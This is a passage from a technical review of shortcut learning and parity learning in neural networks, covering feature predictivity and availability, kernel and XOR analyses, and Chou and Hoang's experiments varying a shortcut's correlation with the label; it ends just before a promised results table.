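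The researchers also needed networks that relied on the neglected features, but ordinary training on the original pictures rarely produced any. They therefore trained networks on pictures with every combination of features, labelled by the neglected feature alone. When shape determines the label, colour matches the label in a third of these pictures, which is the rate expected by chance with three classes. The networks that had ignored shape could therefore learn it, but they needed balanced data to do so.

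### Predictivity and availability

How strongly a network relies on a feature depends at least on how reliably the feature indicates the label in training and how easily the network can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues call these *predictivity* and *availability*. To vary the two separately, they generated data from a core feature and a shortcut. Each feature was a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +μ for one class and −μ for the other. Predictivity, ρ, is the probability that the number's sign matches the class, so μ = 1.28 gives ρ = 0.9. They then multiplied each feature by an amplification factor and placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. A larger factor makes the feature more available without changing its predictivity.

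The core feature predicted the label correctly only 90% of the time, so even a statistically optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

When the shortcut and the core feature both had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards it. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased than linear ones.

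Size can make a feature available in images. In one experiment, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the label, and a ResNet relied on the circle when it was sufficiently larger, even if the square was the better predictor. Hermann and colleagues improved a ResNet's accuracy on conflicting pictures in a version of Waterbirds by enlarging the bird or by removing patches or colour from the background. None of these changes affects how often the background matches the label, so two datasets with the same r can produce different amounts of shortcut learning.

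For wide two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for how the two properties trade off. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification. A shortcut with ρ = 0.85 has μ = 1.04, so it outweighs a core feature with ρ = 0.9 once its amplification is 1.24 times the core feature's. A shortcut with ρ = 0.6 needs about 5 times the core feature's amplification, and one with ρ = 0.51 needs about 51 times. The required amplification grows without limit as ρ approaches 0.5, so a feature with no correlation with the label cannot dominate, however available it is.

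The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it depends on several approximations. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, which suggests a small effect, but the bias in the experiments was large.

The same analysis finds no availability bias in linear networks. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' result, in which linear classifiers relied on a shortcut ten times as large as the core feature. But the analysis assumes very little variation within each class and no noise dimensions, so a classifier cannot memorise the conflicting examples.

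### Learning speed in the kernel account

In a very wide network, each parameter may change so little during training that a fixed function, the *neural tangent kernel* k(x, x′), describes the whole process. It measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. The network's output can be split into components, the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, each with an *eigenvalue* λ. With squared loss and learning rate η, the error in each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt) over training time t, so a component with twice the eigenvalue takes half as long to learn.

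Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this framework to explain why networks learn shortcuts quickly. They study linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, such as landbirds on land and waterbirds on land. If the cluster means are at right angles to one another, each cluster has its own component. For a cluster that contains a share π of the data and has mean μ, the eigenvalue and the final weight of its component (leaving out the sign, which depends on the class) are

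λ = σ² + π‖μ‖²

w = π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²),

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also have more influence on the finished network.

Suppose the four groups of bird pictures form four clusters whose means have length 1. At r = 0.9, each agreeing cluster contains 45% of the data and each conflicting cluster 5%. On balanced data, each cluster contains 25%.

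| Cluster's share of the data | Eigenvalue, σ² = 1 | Final weight, σ² = 1 | Eigenvalue, σ² = 0.01 | Final weight, σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

The feature that a network learns first doesn't necessarily have the most influence at the end of training. At a variance of 0.01, the network learns the large clusters almost eight times as fast as the small ones but ends up giving both similar weights. At a variance of 1, it learns the large clusters only 38% faster, but their final weight is more than six times as large.

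We can convert these cluster weights into weights on the core feature and the shortcut. The model classifies by the bird alone when all four clusters have equal weights, and also uses the background when the weights of agreeing and conflicting clusters differ. At r = 0.9 and a variance of 1, the core weight is half the sum of 0.31 and 0.05, or 0.18, and the shortcut weight is half their difference, or 0.13. On balanced data, the core weight is 0.20 and the shortcut weight is zero.

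A background can have a large eigenvalue even on balanced data, for instance because it covers most of the picture. But the initial error in a component is proportional to that component's correlation with the label. If the correlation is zero, the network has nothing to learn along that component, even if a large eigenvalue would have made learning fast.

Lim and colleagues also argue from their analysis that max-margin bias cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. They prove that a very strong spectral decoupling penalty gives the same decision boundary as squared loss, which still gives larger clusters more weight. But the variance that produces this effect also makes the core feature noisy. In the example with a variance of 1, the classifier for r = 0.9 gets about 76% of agreeing and 54% of conflicting examples right, or 74% overall. A classifier that uses only the core feature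 gets 69% of both right. The shortcut therefore adds information, so using it is statistically reasonable. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are still slightly unequal, but the classifier makes almost no errors. Puli and colleagues consider a perfect core feature, so the two accounts mostly apply to different data.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is empirical. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet on Waterbirds and CelebA and used its test predictions to infer which "shortcut label" it had learned. This label was better aligned with the kernel's large-eigenvalue components than the true label was. The shortcut label matched the network's predictions by construction, but its alignment with the kernel is a separate finding. In another experiment, they added a patch to images of digits as a shortcut, and the shortcut's alignment increased as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

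### A simple shortcut and an XOR rule

A linear network can't show what happens when the core rule is nonlinear and the shortcut is linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither bit alone predicts the label. The third bit is the shortcut and equals the label with probability r. The other bits are noise.

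Both layers of a two-layer ReLU network are trained on the standard loss. Every training step uses new examples, so there is no fixed training set for the network to memorise.

Each unit has an output weight, which determines whether the unit raises or lowers the network's output. In the very short first phase of training, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as its output weight. In the second phase, the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate but start behind by a factor of about √d. The shortcut correlates with the label directly, so training pushes every unit towards it, while the push towards XOR depends on how far a unit's random initial weights already point in that direction. By the end of the second phase, the network's predictions follow the shortcut on almost all inputs.

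The third phase takes up most of the training. Agreeing examples now have large margins, so the shortcut weight grows more slowly. The large shortcut weight also exponentially suppresses the growth of the XOR weights, which is a form of gradient starvation.

The main theorem applies to a network trained for about as long as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. With high probability, its accuracy at the end of training is at least 1 − d^(−C) on agreeing examples and at most d^(−C) on conflicting ones, where C is a positive constant. For large d, the network therefore gets almost all agreeing examples right and almost all conflicting ones wrong.

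The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples, 1 − r, to be much smaller than 1/log d, so r must approach 1 as the number of bits grows. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a fixed r such as 0.9. Only the third phase needs this condition. The shortcut weight keeps growing only while the average margin stays below log(r/(1 − r)), which is 2.2 at r = 0.9. If the margin exceeds that value, the shortcut weight shrinks and the XOR weights can grow.

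In simulations with 100 bits, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network eventually classified both groups correctly when the share of conflicting examples was large enough. Several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, or 2.5 million examples at 5,000 per step. The network did not completely forget the shortcut, which stayed in a separate set of units.

For a simplified model with a single unit, they derive how long the XOR weight takes to overtake the shortcut weight once the latter has levelled off:

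τ = log(√γ / w₀) / (2r(1 − r)γ), with γ = log(r/(1 − r)),

where w₀ is the XOR weight at that point. For w₀ = 0.01, τ is about 13 at r = 0.9 and 59 at r = 0.99. A stronger correlation therefore delays the core feature, and the delay becomes infinite only as r approaches 1.

This formula doesn't predict what happens on balanced data, because the simplified model sets the unit's output weight equal to its shortcut weight, so removing the shortcut also switches off the unit. The denominator, which is the growth rate of the XOR weight, therefore falls to zero at r = 0.5. It is largest at r ≈ 0.82, but for the same reason this is not evidence that a moderate shortcut speeds up the learning of XOR.

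At r = 0.5, the third bit is unrelated to the label, and the inputs are uniformly distributed over all combinations of bits. The push that starts the shortcut's growth is proportional to r − 1/2, so it is zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar exclude this value from their theorem, but Glasgow (2023) had already analysed it in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. She proves that the same kind of network, trained in essentially the same way, learns XOR from uniform data and needs d times a power of log d examples to do so. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d² examples, so the kernel account would overestimate how many the network needs.

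In Glasgow's analysis, the units at first develop almost independently, and some begin to pick out the first two bits. In these units, the weights of both layers then reinforce each other and outgrow those of the other units, so only a small fraction of the units have to learn the rule.

Balancing the training data removes the failure in this task. When r is close to 1, the network fails because it learns the shortcut first. At r = 0.5 there is no shortcut to learn, so it succeeds. This result assumes a steady supply of new examples and a core rule that depends on only two bits. Parities of many bits are much harder to learn.

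### Shortcuts and core features on separate inputs

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) ran experiments on longer parities in *Complexity Matters*. In one task, the label was the parity of ten bits and the shortcut was the parity of four other bits. They trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on new examples at every step and varied both r and the complexity of the shortcut.

The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Learning time changed little until the correlation, r, passed a threshold, and then rose steeply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. But the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at r = 0.99.

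The shortcut has an advantage from the first step. For a shortcut that is a parity of s bits and a core feature that is a parity of c bits, with n bits in total, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply that the initial push towards the shortcut exceeds the push towards the core feature by a factor of roughly

(2r − 1) · n^((c − s)/2).

With s = 4 and c = 10, the second term is n³, so the shortcut has a large lead even if r is only slightly above 0.5. The factor is zero when r is exactly 0.5.

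They also calculate how much a learned shortcut slows the core feature down. Once the part of the network that computes the shortcut has reached its best possible output, it gives agreeing examples a margin of log(r/(1 − r)) and conflicting examples the same margin with a minus sign. An agreeing example then has influence 1 − r, and a conflicting one has influence r. Multiplying by the shares of the two groups gives r(1 − r) for each, or 2r(1 − r) in total, compared with 1/2 if the network had not learned a shortcut. The push towards the core feature is therefore

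4r(1 − r)

times its normal strength. This is 0.36 at r = 0.9 and 0.04 at r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, the conflicting examples make up 1% of the data but provide half of the remaining push. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing, so it describes the start of core learning rather than the whole process.

This kind of slowdown can become a lasting failure if training stops too early or the data run out. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse performance on datasets of limited size. They also suggest that a small network might never learn the core feature, because the units that compute the shortcut tend to keep computing it, which uses up part of the network's capacity.

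Networks do not always learn one feature clearly before another. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks on *staircase functions*, which are based on sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can learn these term by term, and each term makes the next one easier to learn. When both the core feature and the shortcut were staircase functions, the networks learned them at the same time. Some methods for reducing shortcut learning stop training early and treat the examples that the network still gets wrong as the conflicting ones. These methods identified the conflicting examples poorly on the staircase data.

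In all these Boolean tasks, the shortcut and the core feature depend on different bits, so a network that has learned the shortcut has learned nothing about which bits matter for the core feature. In Chou and Hoang's parity task, both depend on the same five integers. A network that learns the parity of the largest integer has learned to tell odd from even, which it also needs for the parity of the sum.

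## How can training fail when no simple feature predicts the label?

Even without a shortcut, training can fail if the core feature is hard enough to learn. The standard example is *parity*. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from labelled examples which k bits matter.

Suppose the bits are independent and *uniform*, meaning +1 and −1 are equally likely. If five bits are relevant, someone who knows four of them still can't predict the label better than chance, because the fifth bit is as likely to reverse the product as to leave it unchanged. No single bit correlates with the label, and neither does any combination that leaves out a relevant bit.

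The examples still contain enough information to identify the rule. As Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, an algorithm designed for parity can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the relevant bits. The number of examples it needs is only proportional to d.

Gradient descent learns through small improvements, but almost none are available when the label is the parity of a few uniformly random bits. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out that all wrong guesses about which bits are relevant perform equally badly. If five bits are relevant, a guess that includes four of them does no better than one that includes none. With 128 bits in total, there are about 265 million possible guesses.

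The problem appears in the first training steps. The gradient for the weight between bit x_j and a ReLU unit depends on the average of y·x_j, where y is the label, over the inputs that activate the unit. If every input activated the unit, this average would be zero for every bit. A typical unit is active on only some inputs, which leaves a weak signal. Shoshani and Shamir prove that this signal is tiny when the parity's length, k, is large. With random Gaussian weights, the squared correlation between the label and whether a unit is active averages less than 6e^(−k/4), or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 100. If each step also includes a little random noise, training is almost a random walk and takes exponentially many steps in k to make noticeable progress.

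Their theorem uses a simplified loss, and its constants are loose. If the noise and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the network is wide enough to represent the rule, the theorem covers only parities of more than 1,000 bits. For shorter parities, *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a two-layer network can learn a k-bit parity from about d^(k−1) examples, where d is the number of input bits. For XOR this is about d, in line with Glasgow's result. For a parity of five out of 128 bits it is about 270 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

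### What changes when the bits are biased

Now suppose the bits are still independent but have mean m, so that each is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit removes that bit from the product, because x_j² = 1, and leaves k − 1 independent bits. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit adds a bit to the product. The average of x_j·y is therefore

m^(k−1) for a relevant bit

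m^(k+1) for an irrelevant bit.

For k = 5, these correlations are 0.0625 and about 0.016 when m = 0.5, and both are zero when m = 0. The irrelevant bits correlate with the label only because the bits and the label both have nonzero means. Subtracting the product of the two means, m^(k+1), leaves 0.047 for a relevant bit and exactly zero for an irrelevant one.

At m = 0.5, each relevant bit agrees with the label in 53.1% of examples, so it is a very weak shortcut. But unlike the background in Waterbirds, it is part of the core feature, so learning it is progress towards the rule. Each relevant bit the network adds then strengthens the correlation, because the product of j relevant bits has a correlation of m^(k−j) with the label. For one to five bits, that is 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The bias therefore makes parity resemble a staircase function.

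Even a small bias in the input bits can determine whether training succeeds. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a two-layer ReLU network on the parity of five out of 128 bits. Training failed completely on uniform bits, but the network reached perfect test accuracy when each bit was +1 with probability 0.6. At that bias, the mean of each bit, m, is 0.2, so a single relevant bit has a correlation of only 0.0016 with the label and agrees with it in 50.08% of examples. Taking the product of several relevant bits gives a stronger correlation, which grows fivefold with each bit added.

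Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove that gradient training can learn a larger family of logical rules, provided every intermediate result that matters correlates sufficiently with the label. The proof assumes that the network has the same structure as the rule and is trained one layer at a time. They suspect that natural data often have such local correlations. As a simple check, they trained a network on a single 3 × 3 patch from each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was among the network's top five predictions 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Bird photographs with balanced backgrounds probably still contain many such correlations, so uniform parity may be a poor model of them.

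This can work even if no individual bit is biased. In the dataset from *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020), half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The number of relevant bits is odd, so each of them equals the label in that half. Across the whole dataset, every bit has mean zero, but each relevant bit agrees with the label 75% of the time.

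Daniely and Malach prove that a wide enough two-layer network can learn the parity from these data if k is small compared with the number of bits. After one step of gradient descent, the weights of some units approximate the sum of the relevant bits, and the output layer can compute the parity from that sum. Because half of the inputs are uniform, a small overall error means the network has learned the rule on uniform inputs too. A linear classifier on fixed features can't match the network unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with k.

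### From biased data to uniform data

If all the training inputs are strongly biased, the network may learn a rule that works only on similar inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on the parity of 20 out of 100 bits. When the training bits were strongly biased, the training loss quickly fell to zero, but the networks still made errors on uniform inputs.

One bias they tried made each bit +1 with probability 0.95. An input then contains about five −1s, give or take two, while a uniformly random input contains about 50, give or take five. The training data include practically no inputs with around 50 −1s, and many functions that agree with the parity on inputs with around five −1s disagree with it on inputs with around 50.

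A weaker bias would make the two kinds of input more similar, but the signal would almost disappear. At m = 0.2, a relevant bit in a 20-bit parity correlates with the label by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The difference between the correlations of relevant and irrelevant bits with the label, m^(k−1)(1 − m²), is largest when m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1). For k = 20, 97.6% of the bits are then +1, close to the 97.5% in another of Cornacchia and Mossel's experiments. For long parities, the bias that best identifies the relevant bits therefore makes the training data very different from uniform data.

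Their solution is a *curriculum*, which presents different kinds of examples in a chosen order. The network trains on biased inputs until it has picked out the relevant bits, then on uniform inputs, which supply the missing cases. They prove that a two-layer network can learn any parity of an even number of bits this way, in a number of computations polynomial in d, with an exponent that doesn't depend on k. On uniform data alone, gradient methods with limited precision need a number of computations whose exponent grows with k.

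The curriculum requires someone to label new inputs with any chosen bias, so reordering an existing dataset is not enough. It also depends on the rule being the same for both kinds of input. Cornacchia and Mossel construct functions that equal the parity of one set of bits when the input contains few +1s and of another set when it contains many. Training on inputs with few +1s then identifies the wrong bits for the rest. They prove that every curriculum with a bounded number of steps fails on some function of this type.

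Intermediate results can help in a similar way. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one bit can reduce a three-bit parity to a two-bit one. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can solve uniform k-bit parity in log k reasoning steps. For eight bits, a network can take three steps, multiplying the bits in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two results together. Each multiplication combines only two values, as XOR does.

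### The role of the initial weights

Abbe and colleagues study the *full parity*, in which all d bits are relevant. In Chou and Hoang's sum of five integers, every integer is also relevant, so the network doesn't have to rule any out. Even so, whether gradient descent can learn the full parity depends on the initial weights.

If the initial weights of the hidden layer are all +1 or −1, a two-layer ReLU network can learn the full parity to perfect accuracy in a number of steps polynomial in d. With Gaussian initial weights, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

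The network succeeds with ±1 weights because each unit's sum depends only on how many bits have the same sign as their weights, and that number also determines the product of all the bits, up to a fixed sign. Each unit's sum therefore determines the label, and the output layer only has to learn how to read it off. With Gaussian weights, the sum no longer depends only on the number of matching signs. Abbe and colleagues show that the network still succeeds if they add Gaussian noise of order 1/d to the ±1 weights, but not if the noise has a large enough constant standard deviation. What happens between these noise levels is an open question.

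The data and the architecture are the same in both cases, so the balance of the data can't fully explain a failure. Abbe and Sandon (2020) give a more extreme example in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They construct a network and an initial state from which gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. Noisy gradient descent on the full dataset can't do this from any initial state. It learns k-bit parities efficiently only if k stays constant as the number of bits grows. The constructed network is impractical, but it shows that whether gradient descent can learn parity depends on the network, initialisation, batch size and numerical precision.

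### Representation, search and sample size

Training on balanced data can fail for at least three reasons. In a failure of *representation*, no setting of the network's parameters computes the rule. In a failure of *search*, such a setting exists and the data are enough to determine the rule, but training doesn't find it. In a failure of *sample size*, there are too few examples, and the network fits them without learning the rule.

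An attention layer consists of several *heads*, each of which forms its own weighted average of the input. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention layer with k heads, and no other layers, can represent the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, however many dimensions it has and however precise its arithmetic.

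In the proof, each head contributes a ratio of two sums, and every term in these sums depends on at most one bit. Bringing the k ratios to a common denominator produces products of k terms, so each product leaves out at least one of the k + 1 bits. Each product therefore has zero correlation with the parity, and so does their sum. If the network always gave the right answer, that sum would have a positive correlation with the parity, so the network must sometimes be wrong.

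This limit rarely matters for ordinary networks on short inputs. A two-layer ReLU network needs only k + 1 hidden units to compute a k-bit parity, as Shoshani and Shamir note. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that suitably constructed transformers can also compute parity. But according to that work, parity is hard for them to learn because the loss oscillates strongly around some of the key parameters.

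Search can fail even when there are no bad local minima for training to get stuck in. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs along a tree. It proves that no minimum-norm local minimum obstructs these models from learning parity, although gradient descent can't learn parities in general in polynomially many steps.

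Search may also fail because few parameter settings compute parity, but this rarity alone is weak evidence that training will fail. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a randomly chosen transformer almost surely fails to compute parity on sufficiently long inputs. The same is true of a rule that depends only on the first bit, yet transformers learn that rule reliably at moderate lengths. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) emphasises transformers' bias towards functions whose output seldom changes when one bit changes. Parity is the opposite, since changing any relevant bit reverses the label.

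An experiment illustrates the difference between search and sample size. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small GPT-style transformers on the parity of nine out of 18 uniform bits. One set of runs lasted up to 10,000 steps, and the other lasted up to 1.25 times as many steps as there were training examples. Each result is an average over at least five seeds.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Steps in scaled runs | Training accuracy, scaled runs | Test accuracy, scaled runs |
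|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 3,000 | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 10,000 | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 30,000 | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

After 10,000 steps, test accuracy was close to chance with both 2,400 and 80,000 examples, but training accuracy distinguishes the two cases. The transformers had memorised the 2,400 examples but had not yet fitted the 80,000, for which ten times as many steps gave perfect accuracy. Both sets of runs included one with 8,000 examples and the same number of steps, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% gives some idea of the random variation.

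More data solves a sample-size problem but can make search slower. When Paren drew new examples at every step, which made memorisation impossible, the transformers failed to learn parities on inputs of 12 or more bits within 10,000 steps. With 8,000 repeated examples, they reliably learned a parity on 16-bit inputs. Feedforward networks in the same study improved steadily with more data, but this difference may not be due to architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and the learning rate and regularisation also differed.

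*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) investigated why repeating a small dataset helps. A two-layer network learning the parity of six out of 20 bits needed about 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs, even though every step used the whole training set in both cases.

Small datasets still sped up learning when Liu and colleagues chose them so that every bit had mean zero within each class. The speed-up therefore does not depend on the relevant bits correlating with the label by chance. A small dataset with random labels sped up learning by a similar amount. They conclude that chance patterns in the sample make the output layer grow faster, which speeds up learning in the first layer. Adjusting the initial weights or the learning rates of individual layers removed much of the advantage.

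Data can therefore make a rule easier to learn without containing extra information about it. If a network succeeds on imbalanced data and fails on balanced data, the shortcut may have helped by changing the relative size of the layers rather than by providing information about the core feature.

### Grokking and early stopping

A network that has memorised its training examples may still learn the rule later. In this pattern, called *grokking*, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is almost perfect. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) credits its discovery to Power and colleagues, who trained networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding hours on a clock face. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that parities with few relevant bits can also produce grokking.

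A network can make progress before its accuracy suddenly rises. Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that networks learning parity gradually move towards the relevant bits while the error stays flat. They describe this as the slow growth of a "Fourier gap", a difference between the signals for relevant and irrelevant bits that the loss doesn't show.

This makes it risky to stop training early. A common rule is to stop when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves, but on parity, accuracy may not improve until shortly before the network succeeds. Paren's transformers trained on 80,000 examples would have looked like a complete failure to anyone who stopped after 10,000 steps.

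Each run in Paren ended when training accuracy reached 99.99% or the steps ran out, whichever came first. The runs with 2,400 examples therefore can't show whether the rule would have emerged with more training. Testing this would require training well beyond that point and checking whether the weights on the relevant bits were growing relative to the others.

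## What happened when a shortcut's correlation with the label was reduced to zero?

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent because no part of the rule predicts the label on its own. Chou and Hoang added a shortcut to a parity task and varied how often it pointed to the correct label, down to the null ratio, where it carries no information. Two-layer transformers almost never learned the parity rule at the null ratio, and they learned it most often when the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

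### Four tasks with an adjustable shortcut

Each input is a sequence of five integers between 0 and 19, drawn independently. In the main task, the label is the parity of their sum and the shortcut is the parity of the largest integer. The sequence 3, 8, 14, 2, 6 is a conflicting example, because its sum, 33, is odd and its largest integer, 14, is even. Replacing the 3 with a 4 makes the sum even and the example an agreeing one. A second task uses the parity of the first integer as the shortcut. The other two tasks have three classes, because they use the remainder after division by three instead of parity for both the label and the shortcut.

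Half of the integers from 0 to 19 are even, so the main task is to compute the parity of five uniformly random bits, all of which are relevant. The network receives each integer as a separate symbol, so it also has to learn which of the 20 symbols are even.

At every r, the training set contains 16,384 of the 3.2 million possible sequences, or about 0.5%. About 1,640 of the training examples conflict with the shortcut at r = 0.9, and 8,192 do at r = 0.5. One test set contains 2,048 examples that agree with the shortcut, and the other contains 2,048 that conflict with it.

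Chou and Hoang trained transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer. They trained for 15,000 *epochs* (passes through the training set), or 60,000 steps. They used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates according to the recent size of its gradients, and ran 30 seeds for each setting of the four tasks.

A run counts as a success if the network got all 2,048 conflicting test examples right at any of the checks, which took place every 100 epochs, even if its accuracy fell afterwards. One network reached 99.95%, a single error, before falling to 3%, so its run counts as a failure.

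In a two-class task, a network could also get every conflicting example right by always predicting the opposite of the class the shortcut indicates, but it would then get every agreeing example wrong. The two-layer networks trained on the main task at r = 0.9 did not do this, since their accuracy on agreeing examples averaged about 99% at the end of training.

### Success rates in the two-class tasks

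The table shows the number of successes in 30 runs, with weight decay set to 0.1.

| Network | Largest integer, r = 0.5 | Largest integer, r = 0.7 | Largest integer, r = 0.9 | First integer, r = 0.5 | First integer, r = 0.7 | First integer, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
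| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 23 |

Across both tasks, the two-layer networks succeeded in 3 of 120 runs on balanced data and 82 of 120 at r = 0.9. The difference is far too large to be due to chance variation between random seeds. But zero successes in 30 runs doesn't show that success is impossible, because a true success rate of 10% would still produce no successes in 30 runs about 4% of the time.

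The one-layer results are less uniform. With the largest integer as the shortcut, the one-head network did best on balanced data and never succeeded at r = 0.9. With the first integer as the shortcut, both one-layer networks did best at r = 0.7. The one-head network no longer benefited from balanced data when Chou and Hoang raised weight decay to 0.4. It then failed in every run at every ratio, while the two-layer, two-head network still succeeded in 1, 17 and 21 runs as r increased.

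Most one-layer failures at r = 0.7 and above look like ordinary shortcut learning. In the main task, average accuracy was between 90% and 100% on agreeing examples and between 1% and 20% on conflicting ones. At r = 0.9, most of these networks stayed this way throughout training.

The two-layer networks started in the same way at r = 0.9. At an early check, accuracy on agreeing examples was almost perfect, while accuracy on conflicting examples fell towards zero. In the successful runs, accuracy on conflicting examples then rose to 100%, sometimes after a few hundred epochs and sometimes more than 10,000. Accuracy on agreeing examples stayed high apart from brief dips. These networks therefore learned the shortcut first and the core rule later, which is consistent with the theory of gradient starvation. That theory gives no reason to expect them to do worse without the shortcut.

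### Both sides of the null ratio

In a two-class task, the null ratio was the lowest value that Chou and Hoang tried, so the results could reflect either r itself or its distance from the null ratio. The three-class tasks separate these possibilities because their null ratio is 1/3 and the training data had ratios of 0.15, 0.33 and 0.50. The table again shows successes in 30 runs at a weight decay of 0.1.

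| Network | First integer, r = 0.15 | First integer, r = 0.33 | First integer, r = 0.50 | Largest integer, r = 0.15 | Largest integer, r = 0.33 | Largest integer, r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 7 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| One layer, two heads | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two layers, one head | 25 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 28 | 0 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

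With the first integer as the shortcut, both two-layer networks failed in every run at the null ratio and succeeded in at least 80% of runs on either side of it. A ratio of 0.5 was therefore the worst setting for these networks with two classes but one of the best with three. The outcome depends on whether the shortcut carries information about the label rather than on how often it is right.

Contradicting the shortcut does not explain the successes at r = 0.15. With three classes, ruling out the shortcut's label leaves two others, so a network that did only this would get about half of the conflicting examples right. However, 85% of the training examples at this ratio are conflicting, so the test resembles the training data much more closely than it does at r = 0.9 in the parity tasks.

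When the largest integer was the shortcut, the pattern was much weaker. At ratios other than the null ratio, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in only 8 and 5 runs. Depth also stopped helping. The one-layer, one-head network succeeded in 15 runs at r = 0.50, more than any two-layer network did at any ratio. At the higher weight decay, the same one-layer network succeeded in 11 runs, while the two-layer networks succeeded in one of 180 runs across all ratios. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal, and they describe the benefit of depth as their finding least likely to carry over to other settings.

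The sweep is also coarse, with only three ratios per task. None is close to the null ratio, so the results don't show whether a very weak shortcut would be enough to help. They also don't show where above 0.9 the benefit ends. In a parity task it must end by r = 1, where the shortcut and the core rule fit the training data equally well.

### What differs inside the networks

Chou and Hoang computed two gradients for the networks trained on the largest-integer parity task, one from the agreeing test examples and one from the conflicting ones. The *cosine similarity* of the two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The *gradient ratio* is the length of the conflicting gradient divided by the length of the agreeing one.

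Two further measurements concern the attention heads. A head scores each position in the sequence and puts more weight on positions with higher scores. *Size ranking* is the rank correlation between these scores and the sizes of the integers. It is close to 1 in a head that favours larger integers, as a head that picks out the largest one would. *Parity encoding* is the rank correlation between each integer's parity and the information the head passes on from that integer's position, measured along a direction associated with parity. Its maximum is 0.867 because parity takes only two values, so many ranks are tied.

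The table compares networks trapped on the shortcut, networks that failed on balanced data, and the most successful setting. The values are averages over seeds.

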